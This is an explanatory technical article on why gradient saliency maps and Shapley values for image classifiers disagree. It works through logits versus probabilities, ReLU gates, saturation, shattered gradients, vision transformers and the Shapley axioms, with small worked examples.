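# Context dependence of gradient saliency maps for image classifiers

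## Pixels, class scores and contexts

A gradient saliency map shows how strongly an image classifier's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel while all other pixels stay fixed. People use these maps to find which parts of a photograph led a classifier to its answer and which pixels an attacker could alter to most effect. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward among players, instead averages a pixel's effect over many versions of the image with different sets of other pixels removed. The two methods can disagree about the same pixel, partly because a pixel's effect depends on the rest of the image.

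### From pixel values to probabilities

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, with one number per pixel for a grey picture and three for a colour picture (red, green and blue). We write this list as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one number for each possible class. Today's classifiers are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear step. The nonlinear steps make the subject difficult because the effect of changing one input can then depend on the other inputs, which cannot happen in a plain weighted sum.

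The number that the network returns for class $c$ is the *class score*, or *logit*, $S_c(x)$. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. A last step, the *softmax*, turns them into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. Suppose a classifier has only three classes and gives a photograph a score of 4 for bird, 2 for cat and 1 for dog. The softmax probability of bird is then about 84 per cent. If the cat score falls from 2 to 1 and the bird score stays at 4, the probability of bird rises to about 91 per cent.

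A pixel can have a marked effect on a class's probability and none on its logit, so anyone who reports a pixel's effect has to state which output they mean. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, an early and widely used source for saliency maps, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits. They explained this choice when discussing a related task, generating an artificial image that maximises one class's score. An optimiser can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the logits of rival classes. They also tried maximising the probability and found the resulting images unimpressive. Their saliency maps rank pixels by influence on the same score, $S_c$.

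### Attributions and baselines

An *attribution* is a number representing a pixel's or region's contribution to a classifier's output. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) formally define the task as finding a list $R^c = (R^c_1, \dots, R^c_n)$, with one entry per input, for a target output $c$, usually the correct class. Arranged in the shape of the image, the list becomes an *attribution map*. Researchers usually display it as a heat map, with red for pixels that raise the target output and blue for pixels that lower it. Gradient saliency maps often lack this distinction because Simonyan's method discards the sign of each number.

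The unit can be larger than a single pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) also allows square patches, whole objects, and "superpixels", which are groups of adjoining pixels that share a colour and do not cross edges in the picture.

*Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, notes that researchers use attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. But an output's sensitivity to a pixel and the pixel's contribution to that output are different quantities, and they can rank the same pixels in opposite orders.

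A pixel's contribution implies a comparison between the classifier's output with the pixel and its output without it. But the classifier needs a number in every position, so removing a pixel means replacing its value with another, called the *baseline*. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods within one framework and shows that they use a wide range of baselines. Some methods use zeros or a default grey. Others blur the region, extend the neighbouring pixels across it, or fill it with plausible content from a generative model. Others average the output over values drawn from other images.

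Each of these replacements has a drawback. Blurring leaves large, smooth things such as mountains mostly unchanged, so Covert et al. do not count it as full removal. A black baseline has no effect on pixels that are already black. The *Trustworthy Machine Learning* textbook illustrates this with a photograph of a black camera, whose own pixels receive no credit for the answer "camera", though they very probably contributed to it. Zero does not always mean black, either. Simonyan's network took images from which the average image had already been subtracted, so a zero is a pixel of average colour. A replacement that carries content of its own also changes the comparison. Filling a gap in a picture of a cat with a piece of a dog gives evidence about what separates cats from dogs, which differs from the effect of losing that part of the cat. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* warns that the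 choice of reference image has a large effect on the explanation, and that any attribution of this kind should be read as relative to that image.

### Adversarial perturbations

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong class. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, deal mainly with the targeted kind, in which the attacker has a particular wrong class $t$ in mind. Let $\delta$ be the list of changes, one per pixel, and let $c(x)$ be the class that the classifier assigns to image $x$. The attacker then looks for

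$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so the altered image is still a valid image. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change. With $p = 2$ it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and with $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any one pixel. The requirement that the classifier output $t$ is difficult for an optimiser to handle, so in practice attackers replace it with a penalty, such as the amount by which the logit of $t$ falls below the highest logit among the other classes.

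Attribution can help choose which pixels to change before an attack, and can show afterwards which changes contributed most to its effect. Analysing an attack is easier in one respect than explaining the classification of an ordinary photograph, because the original image is a natural baseline. Restoring a pixel's original value removes the perturbation there, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between baselines such as black and grey. Wang and colleagues use this method to divide an attack's effect among its pixels.

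### Context

The *context* of a pixel is the set of values that all the other pixels have at the moment someone measures its effect.

A pixel's importance to a class score depends on its context, the rest of the image, so it has no single value until that context is fixed. For example, one pixel in a photograph of a bird may lie on the edge of the beak. When the eye is visible, the classifier may respond strongly to the beak and eye together, so that changing the pixel disrupts the combination and lowers the bird score considerably. If a leaf hides the eye, the beak could just as well be a twig, and the same change hardly affects the score. The opposite can also happen if either the beak or the eye is enough on its own for a confident "bird" classification. The beak pixel then matters little while the eye is visible and a great deal once the leaf covers it.

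The bird example is invented, but real networks behave similarly. Ancona and colleagues slid a grey square across a photograph and mapped how the output changed with its position. The map depended heavily on the square's size and concentrated on the main subject only when the square was large. They suspected that, in a network that classifies handwritten digits, removing one pixel from a group of white pixels may make little difference, while removing several at once lowers the score. In adversarial attacks, pixels can have a joint effect that they lack individually. Wang and colleagues show a perturbation in which two altered pixels contribute nothing directly to the attack but together form part of a curve that fools the network.

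If a class score is a sum of separate effects, one for each pixel, then the effect of changing one pixel does not depend on the others, even if the effects are nonlinear. The simplest example is a weighted sum, $S_c(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, where changing pixel $i$ by a given amount always changes the score by $w_i$ times that amount. Accurate image classifiers do not have this form, because recognizing a beak depends on how pixels relate to one another.

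### How far the pixel moves

The measurement also requires choosing a step size, which is how much the pixel's value changes. This choice is easy to confuse with the choice of context.

Mucsányi and colleagues give an example of a very small step. One pixel of a cat picture has the colour values 232, 216 and 231. Raising the first value to 233, with everything else unchanged, might lower the cat score from 96.5 to 96.4 per cent. As the step shrinks towards zero, the change in score divided by the size of the step approaches a partial derivative, which gradient saliency uses. The other extreme is to remove the pixel completely by setting it to its baseline value. Both measurements can be made in the same context, with every other pixel unchanged from the photograph.

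Ancona and colleagues put the relation between the two in a formula. Let $x_{[x_i = v]}$ stand for the image with pixel $i$ set to the value $v$ and nothing else changed. Then, for a baseline of zero,

$$S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i=0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x_{[x_i=\alpha x_i]}\big)\, d\alpha$$

The left side is the effect of removing the pixel. The right side is the average derivative as the pixel fades to zero, multiplied by the total change in its value. All other pixels stay fixed throughout. Single-pixel removal therefore measures the effect of a larger change than the gradient does, but it still depends on the same context.

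Step size can matter a great deal even when context has no effect. In Ancona's example, the combined value of two investments after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second for 10,000. Context plays no part in this reversal, because the sum in one investment never alters the return on the other. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same mismatch in a trained regression network. For the inputs with linear effects, the plain gradient gave a relevance close to one throughout, so it did not show how much a given input value had added to a given prediction.

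One can also hold the step fixed at complete removal and vary the context. Let $u(S)$ be the output when only the pixels in the set $S$ are present and the rest sit at their baseline, and let $D$ be the set of all pixels. Covert and colleagues describe two simple measures of pixel $i$:

$$u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad u(\{i\}) - u(\varnothing)$$

The first measure removes the pixel from the complete image, and the second adds it to an image in which everything else is missing. The pixel, the baseline and the distance moved are the same in both, and only the other pixels differ. The two values could be far apart for the beak pixel, because a single spot of colour on a blank ground is unlikely to look like a bird. Each measure uses only one context, whereas the Shapley value is a weighted average over these two and all the contexts in between. The effect of a small step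 can also be measured in several contexts. SmoothGrad, a variant of the saliency map, adds random noise to the image many times, takes the gradient at each noisy copy and averages the results.

Much of the literature uses the terms "local" and "global", which have caused some confusion. For Ancona, a local attribution comes from an infinitesimal step and a global one from a comparison with a baseline. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) draws a similar line and recommends comparing the two kinds separately. Covert and colleagues instead call an explanation local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, so a gradient map and a set of Shapley values for one photograph are both local. Neither usage refers to context. Someone who calls gradients "too local" may mean that the step is too short or that the contexts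 are too few, and a longer step fixes only the first problem.

The dispute over gradient saliency maps is about whether to measure a pixel's importance in a single context or average over many. Wang and colleagues, among others, argue that a score from a single context is an inaccurate measure of that importance. Their opponents argue that an average over many contexts does not accurately describe what the model does at the given image.

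## What the gradient at one image measures

Computing a gradient saliency map takes one forward and one backward run through the network. The forward run gives the class scores for the photograph. The analyst picks a class, usually the one with the highest score, and finds the derivative of that score with respect to every input value by *backpropagation*, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the pixels. Training uses the same procedure to find how a network's error depends on its weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues to the image. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 input values. One backward run gives the derivatives for all of them, whereas removing the pixels one at a time would take about 50,000 forward runs.

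Each pixel of a colour image now has three derivatives, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest of the three. For pixel $p$ with colour channels $k$, in the photograph $x^0$, the map value is

$$M_p = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{p,k}}(x^0) \right|$$

They computed maps for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph and averaged them, so the published maps smooth out the effects of small differences in framing. The definition has hardly changed since. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes saliency as a local measure of sensitivity that takes the absolute gradient as importance, and says the maps look noisy.

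### A linear stand-in for the network

Simonyan and colleagues started from a classifier whose score is a plain weighted sum. There the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, so they replaced it, close to the photograph, with its first-order Taylor approximation:

$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x^0) + \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x^0_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(x^0)$$

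The saliency map shows the sizes of the weights in a linear classifier. This classifier has the same score and gradient as the network at $x^0$, but may differ from it at any other image.

A pixel with a large weight needs only a small change to move the score. If one pixel has a weight of 2 and another a weight of 0.5, raising the score by 0.01 takes a change of 0.005 in the first or 0.02 in the second. Simonyan and colleagues expected the sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and to a fair degree they did. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, boxes derived from their maps had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, although their network was trained without labelled object positions. They still needed a separate colour segmentation to spread each map over the whole object, because the gradient may highlight only the object's most distinctive part. The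 contest result is evidence about where the sensitive pixels are, but it can't confirm that their weights measure a contribution.

Taking absolute values loses the direction of each effect. Suppose a pixel's derivatives are 0.5 for red, −0.5 for green and 0 for blue. Brightening all three channels by the same small amount leaves the score unchanged, yet the map gives this pixel 0.5. It also gives 0.5 to a pixel whose derivative is 0.5 in every channel, where the same brightening raises the score. Two neighbouring pixels with opposite derivatives can also cancel each other's effects, yet both show up as hot spots. An attacker needs the sign to know whether to brighten or darken a pixel. Other methods keep the sign, including gradient times input, which Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, describe as giving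 sharper maps.

The choice between logits and probabilities matters just as much. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The sum is the average of all the logits' derivatives, weighted by the current probabilities. In the earlier example with logits of 4 for bird, 2 for cat and 1 for dog, the probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. A pixel that raises all three logits with a slope of 2 has a value of 2 on the logit map and 0 on the probability map. A pixel that raises only the cat logit, with a slope of 1, has a value of 0 on the bird logit map and about −0.10 on the bird probability map.

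Using probabilities also makes the map fade as the classifier becomes confident, because the bracket shrinks towards zero as $P_c$ approaches one. It also adds a context dependence that the logits may not have. If every logit were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the logit map would be the same for every photograph, but the probability map would still vary because the probabilities in the formula would. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the logit as the quantity to explain in problems with several classes. The other classes' logits matter for an attack, since the attacker wants one of them to become the largest, and a map of $S_c$ alone leaves them out.

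### Gates that the whole image sets

Many image classifiers use the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) as their nonlinear step. It passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so its derivative is 1 or 0. One can think of it as a gate that is open or shut. For a network with $L$ hidden layers, weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ and a last row of weights $v_c$ for class $c$, the chain rule gives

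$$\nabla S_c(x) = v_c\, D_L(x)\, W_L \cdots D_2(x)\, W_2\, D_1(x)\, W_1$$

Each $D_l(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every open gate in layer $l$ and a 0 for every shut one. The weights are the same for all images, so the gradient depends on the image only through the gates. Whether a first-layer gate is open depends on a weighted sum of many pixels, and gates in later layers depend on larger and larger parts of the image. Changing other pixels can therefore change a pixel's derivative even if that pixel stays the same.

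The same product can be written as a sum over paths. A path runs from one pixel through one neuron in each layer to the output, and the product of its weights counts towards the derivative only if every gate along it is open. Closing one gate therefore removes every path through it. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small neighbourhood, has a similar effect. The derivative passes back only to the position that held the maximum, as Simonyan and colleagues explain. If two neighbouring positions hold 0.7 and 0.6, the whole derivative goes to the position holding 0.7. If the 0.6 rises to 0.8, the derivative goes to that position instead, even though the 0.7 is unchanged.

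The smallest case needs two pixels and one gate:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

At $(0.6, 0.3)$ the sum inside the brackets is −0.1, so the gate is closed, and the output and its derivative with respect to $x_1$ are both 0. At $(0.6, 0.5)$ the sum is 0.1, so the gate is open, the output is 0.1 and the derivative is 1. The first pixel is 0.6 in both images, but a saliency map would highlight it only in the second, because its neighbour changed.

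Each derivative correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change to $x_1$, but the prediction fails once the change passes the point where the gate switches. At $(0.6, 0.3)$ the slope is zero, but raising $x_1$ by 0.2 opens the gate and brings the output to 0.1. At $(0.6, 0.5)$ the slope is 1, which predicts that reducing $x_1$ to zero would lower the output by 0.6. The output actually falls by only 0.1, because the gate shuts when $x_1$ reaches 0.5.

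### Mixed second derivatives

If context dependence means that a pixel's derivative changes when another pixel changes, then the *mixed second derivative*, $\partial^2 S_c / \partial x_i \partial x_j$, measures it for infinitesimal changes. It is the rate at which the derivative for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. The matrix of these values for every pair of pixels is the *Hessian*.

The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere. Within each *linear region*, where no gate switches, the network is a weighted sum, so its second derivatives are zero. In the two-pixel example, the mixed second derivative is 0 at both points, even though the derivative with respect to $x_1$ jumps from 0 to 1 between them. That derivative changes only at the border, the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, where the second derivative does not exist. Someone who computed the Hessian of an unmodified ReLU network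 would therefore find no interactions between pixels.

The usual remedy is to replace the ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, which spreads each border over a band. An example is $f_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(1 + e^{\beta(x_1+x_2-1)}\big)$. With $\beta = 10$, the derivative for $x_1$ is 0.27 at $(0.6, 0.3)$ and 0.73 at $(0.6, 0.5)$, and the mixed second derivative is about 1.97 at both points. Far from the border, at $(0.2, 0.3)$, the mixed second derivative is only 0.07. With a sharper curve, $\beta = 100$, it is less than 0.005 at the first two points. The mixed second derivative therefore depends on how much smoothing the analyst applies, as well as on the network.

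Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use mixed second derivatives to find groups of pixels that act together. They first smooth the ReLUs, but not with SoftPlus, the curve described above, because they found that it produced noisy interaction patterns. A separate program, Segment Anything, divides the photograph into regions. Within a region, the search starts at the pixel with the highest score under integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient between a baseline and the image. The search then adds every pixel whose mixed second derivative with the starting pixel exceeds 0.5, continues from the strongest of those, and stops at 2,000 inputs, or 3,000 for CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. Five such groups make up one explanation. The method uses second derivatives only to select the groups. It scores them with gradients averaged along a path from the baseline,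 because second derivatives vanish wherever the network's response is flat.

The threshold applies to the signed value, so the search skips pairs whose value is strongly negative, meaning that brightening one pixel weakens the effect of brightening the other. These may include pairs that can substitute for each other, as the beak and the eye did in one version of the bird example.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared H-Sets with five other methods on four convolutional networks and two datasets, using 1,000 correctly classified images. In their main test, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels with values interpolated from the surrounding pixels, plus noise, and measured how far accuracy fell. H-Sets came first in all eight combinations of network and dataset, by margins of 0.01 to 0.05 on scores that ranged from 0.26 to 0.65. Integrated gradients, which doesn't look for interactions, came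 second in four of the eight. H-Sets took between 16 and 46 seconds per image, while integrated gradients took less than 0.3 seconds.

It is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the mixed derivatives. In one test on ImageNet, the score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the threshold varied from 0.1 to 0.8. Mehrotra and colleagues read this as robustness, but it also suggests that the exact strength of an interaction matters little to the result. The choice of starting pixel mattered more. When the search began at random pixels, its scores on the bird photographs fell from 0.60–0.65 to 0.49–0.57, which was worse than plain integrated gradients on three of the four networks. The experiment shows that mixed second derivatives can help build a good explanation, but it is weaker evidence that they account for the improvement.

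### Steep slopes, flat slopes and saturation

An input's context still matters in networks with smooth activations, which have no hard gates. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output on the logical AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Every neuron applied the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at 0 and 1. Inputs could take any value between 0 and 1, and they rounded these values to determine the correct answer.

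At $(1, 0.37)$ the network's output was 0.11, and at $(1, 0.43)$ it was 0.95. Both points round to $(1, 0)$, for which the right answer is 0. Changing one input by 0.06 therefore turned a correct output into a wrong one, with an average slope of about 14. Where either input was close to 0, the derivative was small. The slope for the second input at 0.4 is thus steep when the first input is 1 and almost flat when the first input is near 0. This is similar to the ReLU example, except that the slope changes gradually here.

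Papernot and colleagues concluded that an attacker should look for inputs with large derivatives and avoid the flat regions, and they built the adversarial saliency map on this idea. However, an input with a small derivative can still decide the outcome, because the derivative measures only the effect of a tiny step. At $(1, 0)$, the derivative for the second input is small, yet moving that input all the way to 1 changes the correct answer from 0 to 1.

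A flat slope at an important input often comes from *saturation*: the output has responded so strongly already that a little more of the input adds almost nothing. It is easy to blame this on context, but saturation can happen with a single input and no context at all. Take

$$f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$$

and let the input go from a baseline of 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 0.993. The derivative is $5e^{-5x}$, which is 5 at the start and 0.034 at the end. The whole output is due to $x$, and a saliency map at $x = 1$ would show it as nearly irrelevant. Averaging over contexts would not help, because there are none to average over. A longer step does: removing the input altogether gives the full 0.993.

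Now add a second input that does the same job:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 1 - e^{-5(x_1 + x_2)}$$

At $(1, 1)$ the derivative for $x_1$ is 0.0002. Removing $x_1$ completely lowers the output by only 0.007, since $x_2$ alone keeps it at 0.993. The longer step no longer reveals the importance of $x_1$, but a change of context does. With $x_2$ at 0, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.993. A blank spot on a saliency map can therefore have either cause, and telling them apart takes at least one removal at the original image and one in another context.

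Ancona and colleagues make the related criticism that the gradient of a highly nonlinear function gives only local information and does not help to compute a feature's marginal contribution, which is the change in output when that feature is added to a given set of others. In both examples, this is a valid objection to reading the gradient as a contribution.

### How far one gradient reaches

A single gradient would be more useful if it also held for similar images. How well it applies to another image depends on how many gates switch between the two.

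In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in untrained networks with random weights. Their simplest network took one number as input, gave one number as output and had 200 ReLU neurons in each layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed slowly from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the derivatives at neighbouring inputs were almost unrelated.

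Their explanation comes from counting paths. Take two inputs, each of which opens half the gates in every layer, with a quarter of the gates open for both. A path that is open for one input then has a chance of one half, at each layer, of staying open for the other. Over $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^L$$

or about 0.001 after ten layers. The formula applies to typical pairs of inputs, whose gates agree no more often than coin flips. Two nearly identical photographs share most of their gates and can have much more similar gradients.

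The correlation depends heavily on architecture. Balduzzi and colleagues found a correlation of $(3/4)^L$ in *residual networks*, which add each layer's input back to its output so that part of the signal skips the nonlinear steps. When these networks also use batch normalisation to rescale signals between layers, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a 100-layer network of this kind, they calculated a correlation of 0.7 if each layer's own contribution is multiplied by 0.1, and 0.1 if it is added at full strength. They saw the same contrast in 50-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where the plain network's gradients had lost their visible structure and the residual network's had kept it.

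This is older work on untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in deep networks, especially those with ReLUs, where small perturbations can change the gradient greatly and erratically while the image looks the same and keeps its class. It leaves open whether the resulting noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method, and averages maps over about 50 noisy copies of each image, as SmoothGrad does. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) also names shattering as a cause of unstable attributions. Both papers give the problem as a reason for choosing another method, and neither gives a decay rate like the one above, so the size of the effect in a trained classifier is less certain than its existence.

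A gradient can be unstable and still be correct at each image. If the network's gradient changes between two photographs that look alike, two different maps can both be accurate. The instability is a problem for a reader who wants one explanation to cover both photographs.

### Vision transformers

In a *vision transformer*, the gradient also depends on context through the *attention* layers. The network cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The attention layers then replace each list with a weighted mixture of the lists from all patches, using weights that the network computes from the image. Mehrotra and colleagues left transformers to future work.

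Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, separate what such a layer does to its input from how the layer's own behaviour shifts when the input changes. They write each layer as $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where $L(X)$ is a linear operation whose coefficients depend on the input $X$, and $B$ is constant. A small change $H$ in the input then changes the output by

$$L(X)\,H \;+\; \big(DL(X)[H]\big)\,X$$

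The first term, the *effective transformation*, applies the current operation to the change $H$. The second term, the *operator variation*, arises because $H$ also alters the coefficients, and the altered coefficients act on the whole input. Attention, normalisation and the activation functions all fit this form.

For a ReLU, the coefficients are the gates, which stay constant inside a linear region, so the operator variation is zero there. Attention weights, however, change smoothly with the image. A minimal example to compare with the two-pixel ReLU is $f = x_1 x_2$, where $x_2$ acts as a weight on $x_1$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0.3 at $(0.6, 0.3)$ and 0.5 at $(0.6, 0.5)$, and the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere. Context dependence in a transformer is therefore not confined to borders between linear regions, and the Hessian can detect it without smoothing.

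Results from language models, which use many of the same components, suggest that the second term is substantial. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) tried to reconstruct the outputs of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 from their derivatives at a given input. The ordinary derivatives failed to reproduce the output. When the input-dependent parts were held fixed during differentiation, the reconstruction error was about one millionth of the output's spread. The experiment did not include image classifiers, so it does not show whether the two terms have similar proportions there.

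Wróbel and colleagues argue that the operator variation can amplify small fluctuations and make gradient maps unstable. In their toy example, it dominates the derivative even though the effective transformation hardly changes. Their method discards the operator variation, averages the effective transformation over slightly shifted, rotated and noisy copies of the image, and multiplies the result by the pixel values. In their illustrations, rotating the image by 5 degrees and shifting it 20 pixels horizontally and 8 vertically visibly changed the maps from two other transformer methods, while their own maps kept highlighting the same features. Part of that stability comes from the method's averaging over small shifts and rotations.

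Dropping the operator variation changes what the map shows. Wróbel and colleagues say they want to explain the transformation behind a prediction, not the network's sensitivity to infinitesimal changes in the image. But the discarded term includes every effect a pixel has by changing how much weight the network gives to other patches. An attacker who altered the pixel would cause those effects too, and only the full gradient includes them.

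## How the Shapley value averages over contexts

A gradient describes a classifier at a single image. Measuring a pixel's effect across many contexts requires choosing which contexts to use and how much weight to give each one. The Shapley value specifies both with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 and machine learning researchers later adopted for attribution.

### The game and its formula

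The Shapley value is defined for a *cooperative game*, which is a set of players and a function that assigns a value to every group of players. For an image classifier, the players are pixels or larger patches, and the value of a set $S$ is again $u(S)$, the class score when the baseline fills everything outside $S$. The complete set $D$ has $n$ patches.

Imagine starting from the baseline and revealing the patches one at a time. Each patch changes the score when it appears, and this change is its marginal contribution to the patches already visible. The Shapley value of patch $i$ is the average of the change over all $n!$ orders. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, write it as

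$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[u(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - u(P_i^\pi)\big]$$

where $P_i^\pi$ is the set of patches that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders place the same set $S$ before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the patches before it and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, so the average over orders is also a weighted average over contexts:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[u(S\cup\{i\}) - u(S)\big]$$

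The weight of a single context with $s$ other patches is $1/\big(n\binom{n-1}{s}\big)$. Since there are $\binom{n-1}{s}$ such contexts, together they get $1/n$, whatever $s$ is. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, use this to write the Shapley value as a plain average over sizes,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\Delta_s(i)$$

where $\Delta_s(i)$ is the patch's mean marginal contribution over all contexts with $s$ other patches. The last term, $\Delta_{n-1}(i)$, is the leave-one-out effect.

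With 16 patches, the context in which all 15 other patches are missing gets a sixteenth of the weight, and so does the context in which all 15 are present. The 6,435 contexts with seven other patches present share another sixteenth. Nearly empty and nearly complete images therefore count as much as half-covered ones, although there are far fewer of them. Giving every context the same weight produces a different attribution, the Banzhaf value. With 196 patches, almost all of the Banzhaf value's weight would fall on contexts with 70 to 125 patches present.

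### A bird in three patches

Suppose a photograph has three patches, containing an eye, a beak and some sky. The bird score is 0 for the baseline, 0.2 with the eye alone, 0.2 with the beak alone and 0.9 with both. The sky never changes the score. The six orders give these marginal contributions:

| Order of appearance | Eye | Beak | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| eye, beak, sky | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| eye, sky, beak | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
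| beak, eye, sky | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| beak, sky, eye | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| sky, eye, beak | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| sky, beak, eye | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.45** | **0.45** | **0** |

Covering either the eye or the beak lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0.7. The third patch has an effect of 0. These effects add up to 1.4, more than the whole score, because the eye and beak effects both include the 0.5 that the two patches produce only together. The Shapley value splits that 0.5 equally between the eye and the beak, so each gets 0.2 for its separate effect and 0.25 for the joint one.

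In a modified game, the eye alone, the beak alone and the two together all score 0.9. Whichever of the two patches is added first contributes 0.9 and the other contributes nothing, so the Shapley values are again 0.45, 0.45 and 0. They are the same whether a high score requires both patches or just one of them. The leave-one-out effects do differ, since they are all zero here, whereas covering the eye lowered the score by 0.7 in the original game.

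### Four axioms

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions. Each of them excludes some plausible alternative.

*Completeness*, which game theorists call efficiency, requires the attributions to sum to $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$. The leave-one-out effect violates this requirement, since its attributions in the bird game sum to 1.4 instead of 0.9.

The *null player* axiom gives zero to any patch that never changes the score. This excludes a rule that *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) describes as an alternative requiring little computation. The rule gives each patch its score alone plus an equal share of whatever remains of the complete image's score. The eye and the beak would get about 0.37 each, and the sky would get 0.17 even though it never changes the score. The rule needs only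 $n+1$ evaluations, but it ignores every context larger than a single patch and smaller than the complete image.

*Symmetry* requires equal attributions for two patches that make the same contribution in every context. This rules out revealing the patches in one fixed order, such as left to right. If the eye came first, it would get 0.2 and the beak would get 0.7, even though the two are interchangeable.

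In the bird game, these three axioms already determine the answer. Games without such equalities also require *linearity*, which means that the attributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the attributions for each. This excludes rescaling the leave-one-out effects to make them add up correctly, since the scaling factor would differ from game to game. Linearity is also useful for studying an attack, because the Shapley values for the gap between two logits are the differences between the values for each logit. Shapley values for probabilities can't be derived from those for logits in this way, because the softmax is not linear.

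The uniqueness proof applies once someone has chosen $u$. It does not determine whether the players should be pixels or patches, whether to explain a logit or a probability, or what should replace a missing patch. Two analysts who make these choices differently can both satisfy all four axioms and still get different maps for the same photograph.

Kwon and Zou also question whether completeness matters when people only want a ranking. Doubling every attribution breaks completeness but leaves the order unchanged. Completeness matters more when someone wants to say what share of a score a region accounts for.

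### Estimating the values

Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires scoring every set of players, and $n$ players form $2^n$ sets. Sixteen patches form 65,536 sets, which take about eleven minutes to score at 10 milliseconds each. The 196 patches of a typical vision transformer form about $10^{59}$ sets. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 25 players.

The simplest way to stay below that limit is to use large patches. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) divides ImageNet photographs into a four-by-four grid and computes exact values for the 16 players to test estimates against. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) uses the same grid on CIFAR-10, with grey as the baseline and the logit of the predicted class as the score. It allows its estimators at most 200 evaluations per player, or 3,200 per image.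 A coarse grid loses detail, however. In a photograph 224 pixels square, each patch would cover 3,136 pixels and get a single value, so the map could not distinguish the edge of a beak from the background in the same patch.

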